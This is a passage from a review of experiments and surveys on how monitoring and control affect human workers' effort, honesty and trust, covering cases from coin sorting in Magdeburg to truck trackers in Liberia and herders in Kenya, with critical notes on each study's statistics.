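| Reopened the instructions while working | 9.6% | 4.2% | Borderline (p = 0.07) |
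| Played or regularly watched lacrosse | 8.9% | 4.7% | No |

All three results are in the same direction, though only the first is clear. None shows that motivation itself caused the stronger reaction, because the experimenters could not randomly assign it. People who put effort into a dull task may also differ from others in ability or in how they respond to rules.

Control also did more harm on some pictures than on others. Herz and Zihlmann ranked the readable pictures by how often uncontrolled workers got them right and, separately, by how long those workers spent on them.

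| Third of the readable pictures | Loss when ranked by difficulty | Loss when ranked by time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Not significant | 0.16 pictures (3.0%, p = 0.09) |
| Middle | 0.30 pictures (8.3%) | 0.22 pictures (7.2%) |
| Highest | 0.26 pictures (20.5%) | 0.29 pictures (12.7%) |

Controlled workers lost about as many correct answers on the middle third of pictures as on the hardest third. The percentage loss is larger on the hardest third, at 20.5 per cent, because workers rarely got those pictures right in the first place. The employer loses 5.5 per cent if every correct picture has the same value. The same figures imply a loss of roughly 10 per cent if a hard picture is worth five times as much as any other.

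Herz and Zihlmann ran the experiment twice, with 203 workers in December 2018 and 490 in March 2020. They registered what they would test before each trial, which guards against presenting a pattern found in the data as a prediction. Both times they predicted that output would fall overall and that motivated workers would react more strongly. The first plan measured motivation by familiarity with lacrosse, but too few workers knew the sport, so the second used time instead. They noticed the effect of difficulty while exploring the first trial's data and registered it only for the second. The published percentages pool the two trials, so the figure of 20.5 per cent rests partly on the data that suggested the idea.

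A control this weak isolates the loss of motivation because it creates little discipline to offset that loss. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show whether an effective control would benefit an employer. If Herz and Zihlmann had checked the transcriptions and refused to pay for nonsense, the unmotivated workers would have had to improve, and their gains might have exceeded the others' losses. They write that even moderately effective controls will probably raise performance overall.

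The experiment also doesn't show why the motivated workers did worse. They may have resented the distrust, or concluded from the limit that the employer cared only about how many pictures they skipped. The limit began partway through the job, so the result may not apply to people who join a firm knowing that it meters its staff.

### Trackers on Liberian trucks

In both experiments the employer treated good and bad workers alike. de Rochambeau (2017), in *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*, let managers choose which drivers to monitor. She offered 62 trucking firms in Liberia free GPS trackers for a random selection of their 152 trucks. Bad roads and heavy rain make journey times there so unpredictable that a driver can take long breaks, or carry paying passengers on the side, without raising suspicion. Even so, managers left trackers off 35 per cent of the selected trucks. They tended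 to install them on the trucks of drivers who had been slower, had had more accidents, had broken more rules and got on less well with their manager.

Drivers with trackers travelled 58 per cent faster, with no detectable increase in accidents or repair costs. Trucks without trackers produced no location records, so de Rochambeau calculated speeds from interviews. Managers might exaggerate the benefit and drivers had reason to play it down, but both groups' answers gave similar estimates. The exact size of the effect still deserves caution, because in her fullest estimate trackers reduced breaks by about 25 per cent of journey time, although breaks had taken up only 13 per cent of the average journey at the start.

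The results were worse among the drivers managers had been least inclined to monitor. De Rochambeau scored every driver from 0 to 1 on how likely the manager was to install a tracker, given the driver's record and relationship with the manager. Managers also rated how well each driver followed the firm's rules and looked after the truck, neither of which a tracker measures directly. After she selected a truck for tracking, both ratings tended to rise for drivers who scored above about 0.6 and fall for those who scored below it.

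These ratings have two weaknesses. A manager might learn from a tracker that a trusted driver had been making detours all along, which would lower the rating even though the driver had not changed. The low-scoring drivers were also the least likely to receive the tracker their truck qualified for, so the estimate for them includes many who never drove with one. The first weakness does not easily explain why the low-scoring drivers also became less likely to say, in their own interviews, that they liked working for the firm.

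De Rochambeau explains the pattern with a model adapted from later work by Bénabou and Tirole. A driver who works hard when nobody is watching shows his manager that he does not need watching. Once he has a tracker, the manager cannot tell whether he is conscientious or afraid. If $E$ again stands for how tight the metering is, average effort is

$$\bar a = \frac{\bar v_a + \bar v_m E}{k} + \frac{\mu}{1 + rE^2}$$

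Here $\bar v_a$ is the drivers' average intrinsic motivation, $\bar v_m$ is the average weight they give to rewards and penalties, and $k$ is the cost of effort. The ratio $r$ compares how much drivers vary in their concern for rewards with how much they vary in intrinsic motivation, and $\mu$ is how much a driver cares about being thought conscientious. Tighter metering raises the first term, which is the discipline effect, and shrinks the second, because hard work under a tracker is weaker evidence of a driver's character.

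When $\bar v_a$, $\bar v_m$, $k$ and $r$ all equal 1, raising $E$ from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the effort of drivers with a $\mu$ of 1 from 2.3 to 2.8, but reduces the effort of those with a $\mu$ of 3 from 3.9 to 3.4. The drivers with a $\mu$ of 3 still work harder than the others, so a manager who compares his drivers with each other after fitting the trackers would not notice the decline. He would have to compare each driver's effort before and after the trackers were fitted.

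Other employers have fitted trackers without finding such losses. Kelley, Lane and Schoenholzer (2020) found in *Monitoring in Target Contracts* that receiving tracking data led minibus owners in Kenya to demand less money from their drivers. The drivers took fewer risks, and the owners' profits rose. The drivers also worked 12 per cent longer, according to PEDL, the research programme behind the trial. A driver who gets better terms along with a tracker has less reason to resent it. Mace's *The Principal-Agent Problem and Employee Monitoring* reports that a state-run vehicle-monitoring scheme cut fuel, repair and accident costs with no sign of poorer performance or more absence. Such an average can still hide a minority who became less willing, as the Liberian average did.

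### The mix of workers and the mix of tasks

These results are compatible because checks restrained fundraisers with few scruples, while a limit on skipped pictures could only discourage transcribers who did not need restraint. Most workplaces employ both kinds, so the mix matters, as it did in the minimum-effort game.

The tasks affect the result as much as the workers do. Suppose the insurance company has 100 claims clerks, of whom 40 idle when nobody is watching and 60 are conscientious, and it installs software that counts closed files. Each idler now closes five more simple files a day, worth 10 apiece, so the company gains 2,000. Each conscientious clerk becomes a little less careful and mishandles one more complicated file a day. If each mistake costs 20, the company loses 1,200 and is still 800 better off overall. If each costs 50, it loses 3,000 and is 1,000 worse off. The clerks'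 behaviour and the 200 extra files the manager sees are the same in both cases.

An employer who knows her staff can do better than meter everyone. The Liberian managers seem to have guessed fairly well which drivers would respond, but most of their firms had only a few trucks. A company with thousands of clerks knows less about each of them. It may be able to make more of them honest by treating them well, if good treatment is why the fundraisers who felt well treated were more honest.

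## When one part of a job is checked: the coin-sorting experiment

The transcribers who resented the limit on skipped pictures could do little in response except make more mistakes. Belot and Schröder gave their workers a job in which they could misbehave in several ways, and checked for only one of them.

Belot and Schröder recruited 91 students at the University of Magdeburg with notices offering about €20 for two or three hours' work at home. Each student picked up four boxes in the morning, containing 780 euro coins worth €114.70 in all, and chose an exact time the next afternoon to return them. The job was to record every coin's value and country of origin. The researchers wrote down when each student arrived and later checked every box for errors and missing coins.

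One group heard nothing about checks and received €20 on returning the boxes. The others learned at the start that Belot and Schröder would check one box at random and hold back part of the pay until after the check. A student with too many mistakes in that box lost that part of the pay.

| | No checks | Checks, €1 penalty | Checks, €15 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| Mistakes allowed in the checked box | No limit | 10 | 2 |
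| Average mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Students with 10 or more mistakes | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Reported working time (minutes) | 112 | 113 | 124 |
| Average delay (minutes) | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Rise in the chance of being late | – | 35 points | 36 points |
| Students who stole coins | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The €1 penalty had no visible effect on accuracy, and there was little reason to expect one. The averages appear to cover all four boxes, so a typical student made two or three mistakes per box and was unlikely to make more than ten. Like the limit on skipped pictures, the penalty put almost no pressure on participants.

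Students facing the €15 penalty made a third fewer mistakes than unchecked students. Belot and Schröder report a 40 per cent fall, but their estimate is on a logarithmic scale and converts to about 33 per cent. They also report the fall as highly significant, which is too confident because their regression assumes that the variance of the number of mistakes equals its average. Among unchecked students, the variance was about 26 times the average because a few of them made a great many mistakes. A plain comparison of the two groups' averages gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 10 fewer mistakes to 4 more. The penalty also did not increase the share of students with at most two mistakes, which was 37 per cent without checks and 35 per cent with the penalty.

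The evidence on lateness is firmer but still imprecise. The 95 per cent intervals for the two increases run from roughly 10 to 60 percentage points. In another regression, checked students are estimated to have returned more than 140 minutes later than unchecked ones, relative to their appointments. That figure mostly reflects a few unchecked students who came back extremely early, and the average delay was under ten minutes in every group.

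### From lateness to distrust

Belot and Schröder settle on retaliation as the explanation largely by ruling out alternatives. Checked students sorted no worse than the others, which counts against both Bénabou and Tirole's account and Sliwka's. Belot and Schröder expected retaliation to produce the pattern they found, with more lateness but no worse sorting and no more theft. The lateness also affected the people students would have been retaliating against, since Belot and Schröder ran the job themselves.

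Effort substitution, meaning that students were late because careful work took longer and not out of resentment, does not explain the lateness under the €1 penalty. Those students made about as many mistakes as the unchecked group and reported working less than a minute longer. Under the €15 penalty, students reported working about 13 minutes longer, but that difference is not statistically significant and is very small compared with the 27 hours or more that every student had between collecting the boxes and returning them. When Belot and Schröder adjusted for mistakes and working time, the estimated increases in the chance of being late stayed about the same, at 36 and 39 percentage points. The working times are the students' own estimates, but even large errors in them would hardly make effort substitution a plausible explanation.

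Comparing the two penalties helps to separate the effect of distrust from that of lost pay. Lateness rose by almost the same amount under both, although students could lose fifteen times as much under the larger one. Belot and Schröder therefore conclude that students "just dislike being distrusted". But each group had only about 30 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference between the penalties' effects.

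Students in both checked groups also had to make a second trip, usually a day later, to collect the rest of their pay. Belot and Schröder mention this inconvenience when they set out their predictions, but their design cannot separate its effect from that of the insult of being checked. Someone who has to come back another day for a single euro might feel entitled to be a few minutes late.

The students may simply have concluded that the employer cared about mistakes and not much about lateness, because there was a penalty for mistakes and none for lateness. They would get that impression whether the penalty was €1 or €15, and it would not encourage theft, because they already knew theft was wrong. Retaliation is still a reasonable explanation of the results, but the experiment doesn't rule this one out.

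### Lateness but not theft

The nine thieves took twelve coins with a total face value of €1.53 and swapped two more for others of the same face value. They favoured coins that are rare in Germany, including a 50-cent piece from the Vatican that sold for €3 on eBay, so they look more like opportunistic collectors than people taking revenge. Belot and Schröder (2013), in *Sloppy work, lies and theft*, had used a similar coin task to compare pay schemes, with participants reporting their own output. Nearly all the misconduct there was mistakes and inflated reports, with essentially no theft.

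Belot and Schröder found that checks increased lateness, the easiest form of retaliation available, which is a much narrower effect than a general loss of scruples. A general loss should have raised theft as well, and the same students should have tended to steal and be late. But the thieves were not significantly later or sloppier than anyone else, and the correlation between a student's mistakes and delay was only 0.14 (p = 0.17). These tests are weak, because with nine thieves only a very strong link would have shown up. The data are also compatible with checks raising or lowering the rate of theft by about 13 percentage points, so a larger sample might show a wider spillover.

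The €1 penalty made the employer wait about four minutes longer per student and brought no benefit. The €15 penalty prevented 3.3 mistakes per student but added nine minutes of waiting, or nearly three minutes for each mistake prevented, plus the time spent checking. Belot and Schröder conclude that checks are worthwhile only if the penalty is large and either a strong norm protects the unchecked parts of the job or the gain in accuracy outweighs the damage to them. By their reasoning, an insurer that meters closed files should worry more about its clerks' lunch breaks than about their honesty with customers' money. The version they published in 2016 has the same main findings.

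### Telephone calls to herders in Kenya

Monitoring one part of a job can also improve the parts that aren't monitored. Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, studied 113 young herdsmen in northern Kenya who photographed grazing land with smartphones over 149 days in 2015. For each photograph, the herdsman recorded whether it showed grass, trees or bushes, and how many cattle the land could support. He was paid 5 to 40 cents per submission, depending on the location, for up to ten submissions a day, at least an hour apart.

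A worker's pay did not depend on the quality of his work. But a careful submission took well under an hour, so he could reach the daily maximum without sacrificing quality. During training, the employer had warned that anyone who neglected quality would lose the job and the phone. However, the men worked in remote places and sent in more photographs than the employer could easily inspect, and the employer never dismissed anyone.

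After about six weeks, a supervisor began telephoning 68 of the men every five days. Half of them received a "check-in" call, in which he told them how many submissions they had made the day before and how many they had marked as showing grass. The other half received a monitoring call, in which he gave the same counts and also told them how often he agreed and disagreed with their judgements about grass, and how many of their photographs were very poor. He reminded them to take photographs in daylight, avoid blur and stand far enough back for a wide view. The remaining 45 men received no calls. Pay and the grounds for dismissal stayed the same for everyone.

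Jensen and colleagues paid online reviewers to judge about a third of the photographs. They looked for blur and bad angles, which the monitoring calls covered, and for backlighting and other defects, which the calls did not mention.

| | No calls | Check-in calls | Monitoring calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred or badly angled, before calls | 12.4% | 11.8% | 13.2% |
| Blurred or badly angled, during calls | 13.0% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
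| Backlit or otherwise poor, before calls | 19.1% | 21.2% | 20.1% |
| Backlit or otherwise poor, during calls | 21.8% | 22.8% | 18.7% |
| Men who left the job early | 5 of 45 | 6 of 34 | 0 of 34 |

Jensen and colleagues compared each man with his own earlier work and found that monitoring calls reduced blur and bad angles by 7.3 percentage points, and the unmentioned defects by 4.1 points, relative to no calls. The number of submissions did not change significantly. The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on monitoring calls saved the employer about $1.24.

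Men who received monitoring calls took far fewer blurred and badly angled photographs than before. They improved only slightly on defects the calls didn't mention, and most of the 4.1-point gap there arose because the men without calls got worse. It is also uncertain whether monitoring reduced these defects more than a simple check-in did (p = 0.13). The calls did no detectable harm to the parts of the job they left out and probably helped, but some of the benefit may have come simply from hearing regularly from a supervisor.

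Judgements about grass did not improve, although the supervisor discussed them in every monitoring call. These judgements were hard to verify from a photograph, and even the reviewers often disagreed about them. Men who later said the calls had made their job easier became about 9 points more accurate, while those who found the calls confusing or discouraging did not improve. Jensen and colleagues infer that monitoring helps only when it is done competently, though some men may have viewed the calls more favourably because they were already improving.

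### Why the spillovers had opposite signs

Jensen and colleagues think the monitoring calls raised job satisfaction by showing the men that their work mattered. None of the monitored men left early, which supports this. The survey evidence is weaker, because only 70 of the 113 men answered the final questions. Among those 70, the groups did not differ significantly in wanting further work with the employer. The monitored men seem keener only if everyone who didn't answer is counted as unwilling, which gives 59 per cent of them wanting further work against 38 per cent of the men without calls.

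Fear of dismissal may also have contributed. The contract already allowed dismissal for poor quality of any kind, but the men had seen little sign that anyone was checking. The threat became more believable when a supervisor knew how many of the previous day's photographs were poor, and it covered backlighting as much as blur. Jensen and colleagues cannot rule this out. In Magdeburg the penalty covered only accuracy, not lateness. If this explanation is right, discipline had the same effect in both experiments, improving whatever the threat covered, and the Kenyan result can be explained without a gain in intrinsic motivation.

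The unmentioned defects were also more closely related to the monitored ones than lateness is to coin sorting. A man who takes a moment to steady the phone and frame the scene may also notice that the sun is behind it. The supervisor told him how many photographs were very poor but not what was wrong with each, so the safest response was to take more care over all of them. Students who were told that only mistakes would cost money had no such reason to avoid being late.

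Jensen and colleagues argue that the men did not simply learn to take better pictures, because the calls contained no advice about backlighting and the gains faded once the calls stopped. The estimated gain did halve for blur and bad angles, but for the unmentioned defects it was if anything larger afterwards (6.7 points against 4.0). Some of the improvement may have been a lasting habit of taking more care.

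The calls could help a herdsman do better because he heard about yesterday's photographs in time for today's work, whereas a student learned the result of the coin check only after the job was over. Praise is unlikely to explain the herdsmen's results. *'Good job!' The impact of positive and negative feedback on performance* (2023) includes evidence that positive feedback on one task improved later performance on a related one, while negative feedback changed neither. But the Kenyan supervisor reported only failures when he discussed photographs, which improved, and both successes and failures when he discussed grass, which did not.

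Jensen and colleagues contrast their findings with Susan Feng Lu's research on American nursing homes, where more monitoring of some aspects of quality made others worse. Families chose homes partly on the monitored aspects, so a home could win customers by shifting effort towards those aspects. The herdsmen had no such reason to neglect the rest of their work, because they earned nothing extra for a sharp photograph. If an insurance manager tells a clerk each week which of her files contained errors, with no bonus attached, her letters might also improve because she writes them with the same attention, but he would have less reason to expect her to become more punctual.

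## Monitoring, moral responsibility and cynicism

The students who returned the coins late may have felt that the employer deserved it. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stripped of agency* that monitoring can cause misconduct even without such a grievance, because watched employees feel less responsible for their own conduct. A claims clerk whose software records every keystroke might let through a payment that looks wrong to her, because she assumes that the system or her manager would have flagged it if it mattered.

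Thiel and colleagues ran a survey and an experiment, and summarised both for managers in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022). They surveyed more than 100 employees across the United States, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were "substantially more likely" to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose.

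A survey like this cannot show that monitoring caused the misconduct, so the researchers gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and an opportunity to cheat. They told half of these employees that they would be under electronic surveillance, and this group cheated more than the other half. The article gives the direction of both results but not their size, so an employer cannot use it to estimate how much extra misconduct to expect.

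### Shifting the blame to whoever is watching

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people break their own moral standards without feeling guilty. *Why does a leader's other-oriented perfectionism lead employees to do bad things?* sorts them into three groups. People may redescribe the act to sound harmless, as when the clerk calls a stolen hour "catching up on rest". They may minimize their own part by spreading the blame or passing it to someone in authority. Or they may play down the harm or belittle the person who suffers it.

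In Thiel and colleagues' explanation, monitored workers pass the blame to authority. Monitoring makes a clerk feel that she has less control over what she does, so whoever watches her seems responsible for the outcome. She then feels less guilt about cutting corners and does it more often, although she may still believe that careless work is wrong.

When Thiel and colleagues questioned their participants, the monitored ones were more likely than the others to hold the authority figure overseeing the surveillance, rather than themselves, responsible for their behaviour. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the experimenters controlled who was monitored but not who felt responsible. Someone who has just cheated may also blame the supervisor as an excuse. Testing this link would require changing how responsible people feel while keeping the monitoring the same, perhaps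 by asking half of the monitored participants to sign their work.

Displaced responsibility and retaliation should harm different people. A clerk who wants to get back at the company has no reason to harm its customers, whereas one who no longer feels responsible may be careless with anyone. All five kinds of misconduct that Thiel and colleagues list from their survey harm the employer, so resentment could explain them equally well. Another possible explanation is reactance, the urge to resist when someone restricts one's freedom. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a study by Yost and colleagues in which employees who felt more reactance towards electronic surveillance had stronger intentions to misbehave at work.

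The survey's finding on theft also fits poorly with the coin job experiment, where checks had no visible effect on stealing, though the experiment was too small to rule out an effect.

In an experiment by Thiel and colleagues, monitored participants cheated less when they felt fairly treated. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Thiel told BRINK News, in *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, that employees who feel fairly treated are less likely to lose their sense of agency when monitoring begins. On this view, fairness takes effect before any responsibility has shifted.

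A simpler possible explanation is that people who don't receive the money they were promised cheat to make up the loss. To show that fairness protects people from the effects of monitoring in particular, a study must find that it shrinks the gap in cheating between monitored and unmonitored participants. If fair treatment cut cheating from 40 to 20 per cent among monitored people and from 30 to 10 per cent among the rest, monitoring would still add ten percentage points, as it did without fair treatment.

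### Cheating where the monitor cannot see

Surveillance can also reduce cheating, as employers expect. *The Influence of the Presentation of Camera Surveillance on Cheating* describes an experiment in which 86 people worked under one of four conditions. Those who worked in front of a camera that suggested a watching authority cheated significantly less than those with no camera (p = 0.009). One possible explanation for the difference from Thiel and colleagues' result is that monitoring reduces cheating when people expect to be caught, but increases it when they see a gap in the monitoring.

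Laird (2014), in *To Trust or Not*, gave 114 volunteers at an American university a sheet of 20 number grids and five minutes to find the two numbers in each grid that added up to ten. They could earn up to $5, depending on how many grids they solved. Half reported their scores without proof. The others marked the pairs they had found, and Laird checked them. If the unchecked people in a group reported higher scores than the checked ones, some of the unchecked people had probably lied.

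Participants had already spent about an hour on other tasks under one of three conditions, which continued during the puzzle. In the trust sessions, the researchers said they believed people would follow the instructions, and left the room. In some of the other sessions they walked around and watched, and in the rest they pointed a webcam at each desk. The webcams were secretly switched off.

| Condition | Average score, unchecked | Average score, checked | Difference | p-value after Laird's adjustments |
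|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8.26 | 9.68 | −1.42 | 0.59 |
| Human watching | 11.58 | 8.47 | +3.11 | 0.035 |
| Webcam | 8.95 | 8.11 | +0.84 | 0.28 |

People seem to have exaggerated their scores when a person had been watching them, but there is no sign that they did when the researchers had trusted them. The monitoring did little to deter lying because a watcher walking past could not tell whether someone had really found a pair.

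The result is fragile, however. Laird assigned whole sessions to each condition, with only two sessions for each of the six combinations, so one unusually boastful group could have produced much of the difference. His evidence that exaggeration depended on the type of monitoring (p = 0.027) comes from a 41-term model that adjusts for tiredness, gender and confidence in mental arithmetic, which he chose because they predicted people's scores. A plain calculation from the averages and their spread gives a p-value of about 0.11. The webcam group did not differ clearly from either of the other groups, so the experiment offers little support for Thiel and colleagues' finding about electronic surveillance in particular.

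The result of one of Laird's earlier tasks fits the idea of lost agency rather well. During a break, he asked participants for optional feedback. Those who had been monitored more closely were more likely to agree but put less effort into the feedback. Laird suggests that they still felt controlled and so did not treat the request as a free choice. Resentful people would more likely have refused.

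### Watched but not recognised

A stronger claim is that heavy monitoring makes employees cynical. Organisational cynicism is the belief that one's employer is dishonest or cannot be trusted, often accompanied by anger or disappointment. A clerk who has merely stopped feeling responsible may have no opinion of the company, but a cynical clerk will distrust its bonus schemes and promises of promotion as well as its monitoring.

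Direct evidence for this claim is thin. Adiguzel, Karaalioglu and Zehir (2021), in *Analysis of the Effects of Time Pressure and Supervisor Support*, surveyed 417 office workers in Istanbul and report a correlation of 0.505 between surveillance and cynicism, which would be large. But their figures contradict each other. They also report correlations of 0.873 between surveillance and supervisor support, and −0.515 between supervisor support and cynicism. If the two positive figures were right, the third could not be below about +0.02, so at least one of the three must be wrong. Several of their questions about surveillance also concern ordinary hierarchy, such as whether employees need a supervisor's permission to sign their work.

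Jansen, Noorda and colleagues (2026), in *Watched but Not Seen*, have better data on a related feeling that they call misrecognition. They argue that a monitored employee can feel constantly observed but not noticed as a person. The software records every minute of the clerk's day, but her manager may never have asked what she thinks of the claims process. Jansen and colleagues add that handing supervision to a machine may suggest to employees that their work isn't worth a manager's time.

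Jansen and colleagues used answers from 3,089 people in the Dutch workforce, collected in 2018 and 2020. Respondents said whether anyone or anything monitored where they were, how they spent their time, how well they performed and whether they followed procedures. For each, they could name supervisors, colleagues, customers, devices or some other means. To measure misrecognition at work, the researchers averaged three answers on a five-point scale, about whether employees felt they belonged in the organisation, whether their supervisor paid too little attention to their interests, and whether their supervisor cared only about performance and not about their opinions.

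Each extra aspect that devices monitored was associated with a misrecognition score 0.047 points higher. An employee whom devices monitored on all four aspects would therefore score about 0.19 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation, higher than one with no device monitoring. A temporary contract with no prospect of a permanent job was associated with a score 0.4 points higher. Before adjustment for other differences between employees, device monitoring accounts for about 0.6 per cent of the variation in misrecognition.

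Jansen and colleagues found no significant link between misrecognition at work and monitoring by human supervisors, and conclude that electronic monitoring does more harm. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the estimate for supervisors is also positive, at 0.016, and the gap between the two estimates is only about one and a half times its approximate standard error. Laird's results lean the other way, with more exaggeration when a person was watching than when a webcam was.

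Employees with more device monitoring were also slightly more likely to feel excluded or looked down on by society. Jansen and colleagues expected feeling unrecognised at work to explain some of this, but accounting for that feeling removes only about a fifth of the link. They suggest that monitoring also intrudes directly on private life. Yet their survey predates the spread of home working in the pandemic, and the devices they asked about included time clocks. It seems at least as likely that people in closely metered jobs differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

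*It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) draws on workers' accounts from interviews and Reddit posts. One employer required new staff to stay on camera for the entire working day and wrote them up if they went off camera. Some workers thought monitoring could be useful for training and accountability, but many felt that it went well beyond what their jobs required. Both workers and managers were anxious, which fed a culture of distrust. People who discuss surveillance online probably dislike it more than most, so these accounts illustrate the distrust but don't establish how common it is.

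### Which came first

Surveys that find more misconduct or distrust among monitored employees are weak evidence that monitoring is the cause, because employers may monitor more where they already have trouble. The Liberian managers, for example, fitted trackers to the trucks of drivers who had broken more rules.

Suppose that 500 people work at troubled firms, where 30 per cent break the rules, and another 500 at orderly firms, where 10 per cent do. The troubled firms monitor 400 of their staff and the orderly firms monitor 100. If monitoring changes nobody's behaviour, 26 per cent of monitored people (130 of 500) break the rules, against 14 per cent of unmonitored people (70 of 500). Even if monitoring cut misconduct by a quarter, the monitored group would still have a higher rate, at 19.5 per cent. Heavier monitoring at troubled firms could also account for some or all of the weak correlation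 between monitoring and counterproductive work behaviour found when researchers pool many surveys.

Distrust can be a cause of monitoring as well as a result. Kalischko and Riedl's 2021 review, *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, found that most studies link electronic monitoring to lower trust in the employer. It also cites evidence that employers who have little trust in their staff monitor them more. Both could be true in one workplace. Michel Anteby and Curtis Chan have described a "self-fulfilling cycle" in which workers under surveillance try to avoid notice and managers take this as a reason to watch them more closely. Unhappy employees may also be quicker to notice a camera or to mention it in a questionnaire.

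To separate these possibilities, researchers need to measure attitudes as monitoring changes, preferably where the employer did not choose whom to monitor based on past conduct. Few studies of cynicism have done this. The nearest evidence comes from *Examining the Side Effects of Organizational Internet Monitoring on Employees*, a field experiment with 70 employees of a software company. Monitoring their internet use made them less satisfied with the company's internet policy, but employees can dislike a policy without concluding that the people who wrote it are dishonest.

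## Monitoring read as help and monitoring read as distrust

How people react to being watched depends partly on why they think it is happening. Plant and Ryan (1985), in *Intrinsic motivation and the effects of self‐consciousness, self‐awareness, and ego‐involvement*, found that a video camera, or even a mirror, lowered people's intrinsic motivation. In 1993, Michael Enzle and Sharon Anderson varied the reason for the watching. They told some participants that the watcher was checking whether they followed the instructions, others that the watcher wanted to evaluate their performance, and others that the watcher was merely curious. Participants who believed they were being checked or evaluated later showed less interest in the task than people who were not watched, but those who believed the watcher was curious did not.

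The experiment supports half of the distinction between controlling and informational monitoring. A curious watcher neither pressures people nor gives them feedback, so the result is evidence that watching can be harmless, but not that it can strengthen motivation. Employees would also be unlikely to believe that their employer was counting their files out of curiosity.

The reason given for ending monitoring also matters. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a freelancing website. Top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20 per cent after they got permission, without explanation, to switch off their monitoring software. It did not fall among top performers who were told they had earned the permission through their impressive output. The explanation made the permission a compliment, though praise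 alone might have kept them working.

### Control that is not personal

Employers who read their staff's email often justify it by saying that they check everyone and are protecting company property. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, proposed that each justification makes control more acceptable, and tested both with students in Mannheim. They used the minimum-effort game, again with 120 points for the agent and a minimum of 10.

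One group played the original game. In another, a computer replaced the agent half the time and always gave as little as the rules allowed. The principal chose whether to impose the minimum without knowing whether she faced a person or the computer, so a human agent could suppose that the minimum was meant for the computer. For a third group, Schnedler and Vadovic changed only the description of the game, keeping every possible pair of final earnings the same. The agent started with 110 points and the principal with 20, and the agent could give points or take the principal's 20. The minimum now prevented the agent from taking points.

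| | Original game | A computer might replace the agent | The minimum prevents taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who gave less under the minimum | 37% | 9% | 11% |
| Hidden effect on the principal's earnings | −6.9 points | −2.1 points | +6.1 points |
| Principals who imposed the minimum | 23 of 33 | 32 of 33 | 32 of 36 |

Both changes significantly reduced the hidden cost of control. The positive figure in the last column comes from one agent, who gave everything when controlled and nothing otherwise. Without that agent, the hidden effect is slightly negative but still significantly smaller than in the original game.

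In the computer version, about 11 of the 33 agents gave more than 10 points when left free, and only three of them cut their gifts under the minimum. The drop therefore does not simply reflect a shortage of generous agents who might take offence. But an agent's choice counted only half the time in that version, which may have made a protest seem less worthwhile. The third version avoids this problem, and its result is more striking because only the wording changed.

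#### Living up to expectations

Schnedler and Vadovic explain these results with a model of guilt aversion, in which an agent dislikes letting the principal down. He forms a belief, $\mu$, about how much she expects him to give. If he gives $x$, his utility is

$$U = 120 - x - 2\theta\max(0,\ \mu - x)$$

The last term is his guilt, which grows with her shortfall, and $\theta$ measures how strongly he feels it. For each point he gives below $\mu$, he gains 1 and suffers $2\theta$ in guilt. He therefore gives exactly what he thinks she expects if $\theta$ is greater than one half, and only what the rules force him to if it is smaller.

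Suppose $\theta$ is 1 and the agent believes that a principal who leaves him free expects 20 points. Giving 20 is worth 100 to him. Giving 12 leaves him with 108 points but 16 units of guilt, so it is worth only 92, and he gives 20. If she instead sets a minimum of 10 and he takes it as a sign that she expects only 10, he gives 10 without guilt. If he thinks the minimum is there to stop the computer, he has no reason to believe that she expects less of him, and he still gives 20.

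In this model the agent lowers his effort to match the low opinion he thinks his employer has of him, not to retaliate. He would raise his effort again if he learned that she expected more. A manager who installs file-counting software could therefore limit the damage by making clear that he still expects careful letters.

Schnedler and Vadovic call control legitimate when the agent believes that the principal expects at least as much of them with control as without it. Their main theoretical result, that hidden costs arise only when control is not legitimate, is therefore close to a restatement of the definition. The model does not derive which controls people will accept as legitimate, so the testable predictions come from a separate guess that control aimed at everyone, or control that protects property, will qualify. The experiment confirmed the guess, but it did not measure how much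 agents thought principals expected of them, so the agents may simply have been less offended by these kinds of control.

#### When both players are bound

A minimum may also be less insulting if it applies to the person who proposes it. In *Finding the Cost of Control*, Kessler and Leider (2013) had people play a similar game 20 times with changing partners and a minimum of only 4 points. At the start of each round, before learning who would be the agent, the two players could make a non-binding agreement that the agent would give 40, which would leave both with equal earnings. In some versions one player could then impose the minimum, while in others it applied only if both chose it. Players made this choice either after learning their roles or before, in which case the minimum applied to whichever of them became the agent.

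Control made principals worse off only when four conditions held together:

- The players had already established a norm of high effort.
- One player imposed the minimum, and it restricted only the other.
- The minimum was too low to force much effort.
- The agent did not impose control when playing as principal.

When both players agreed to the minimum, it made principals better off. The same was true when no norm of high effort existed.

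Kessler and Leider call the harmful combination a "special case", but much office work could meet the first three conditions. The insurance company's clerks may share a norm of writing considerate letters. The company alone decides to install the software, which does not count the directors' work and cannot force anyone to write a good letter. Kessler and Leider's findings suggest that agreeing on the meter with the clerks, or metering managers as well, might remove much of the resentment. The fourth condition is harder to interpret because the experimenters could not assign people to be the sort who control others.

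Kessler and Leider also describe Hagemann's 2007 attempt to repeat Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. Agents left free gave more when the instructions said that the principal could "force" them to give than when the wording was "constrain" or neutral. Hagemann concluded that participants were doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. The result also fits the idea that agents reward trust, since a principal who declines to force them may seem more trusting than one who declines to constrain them.

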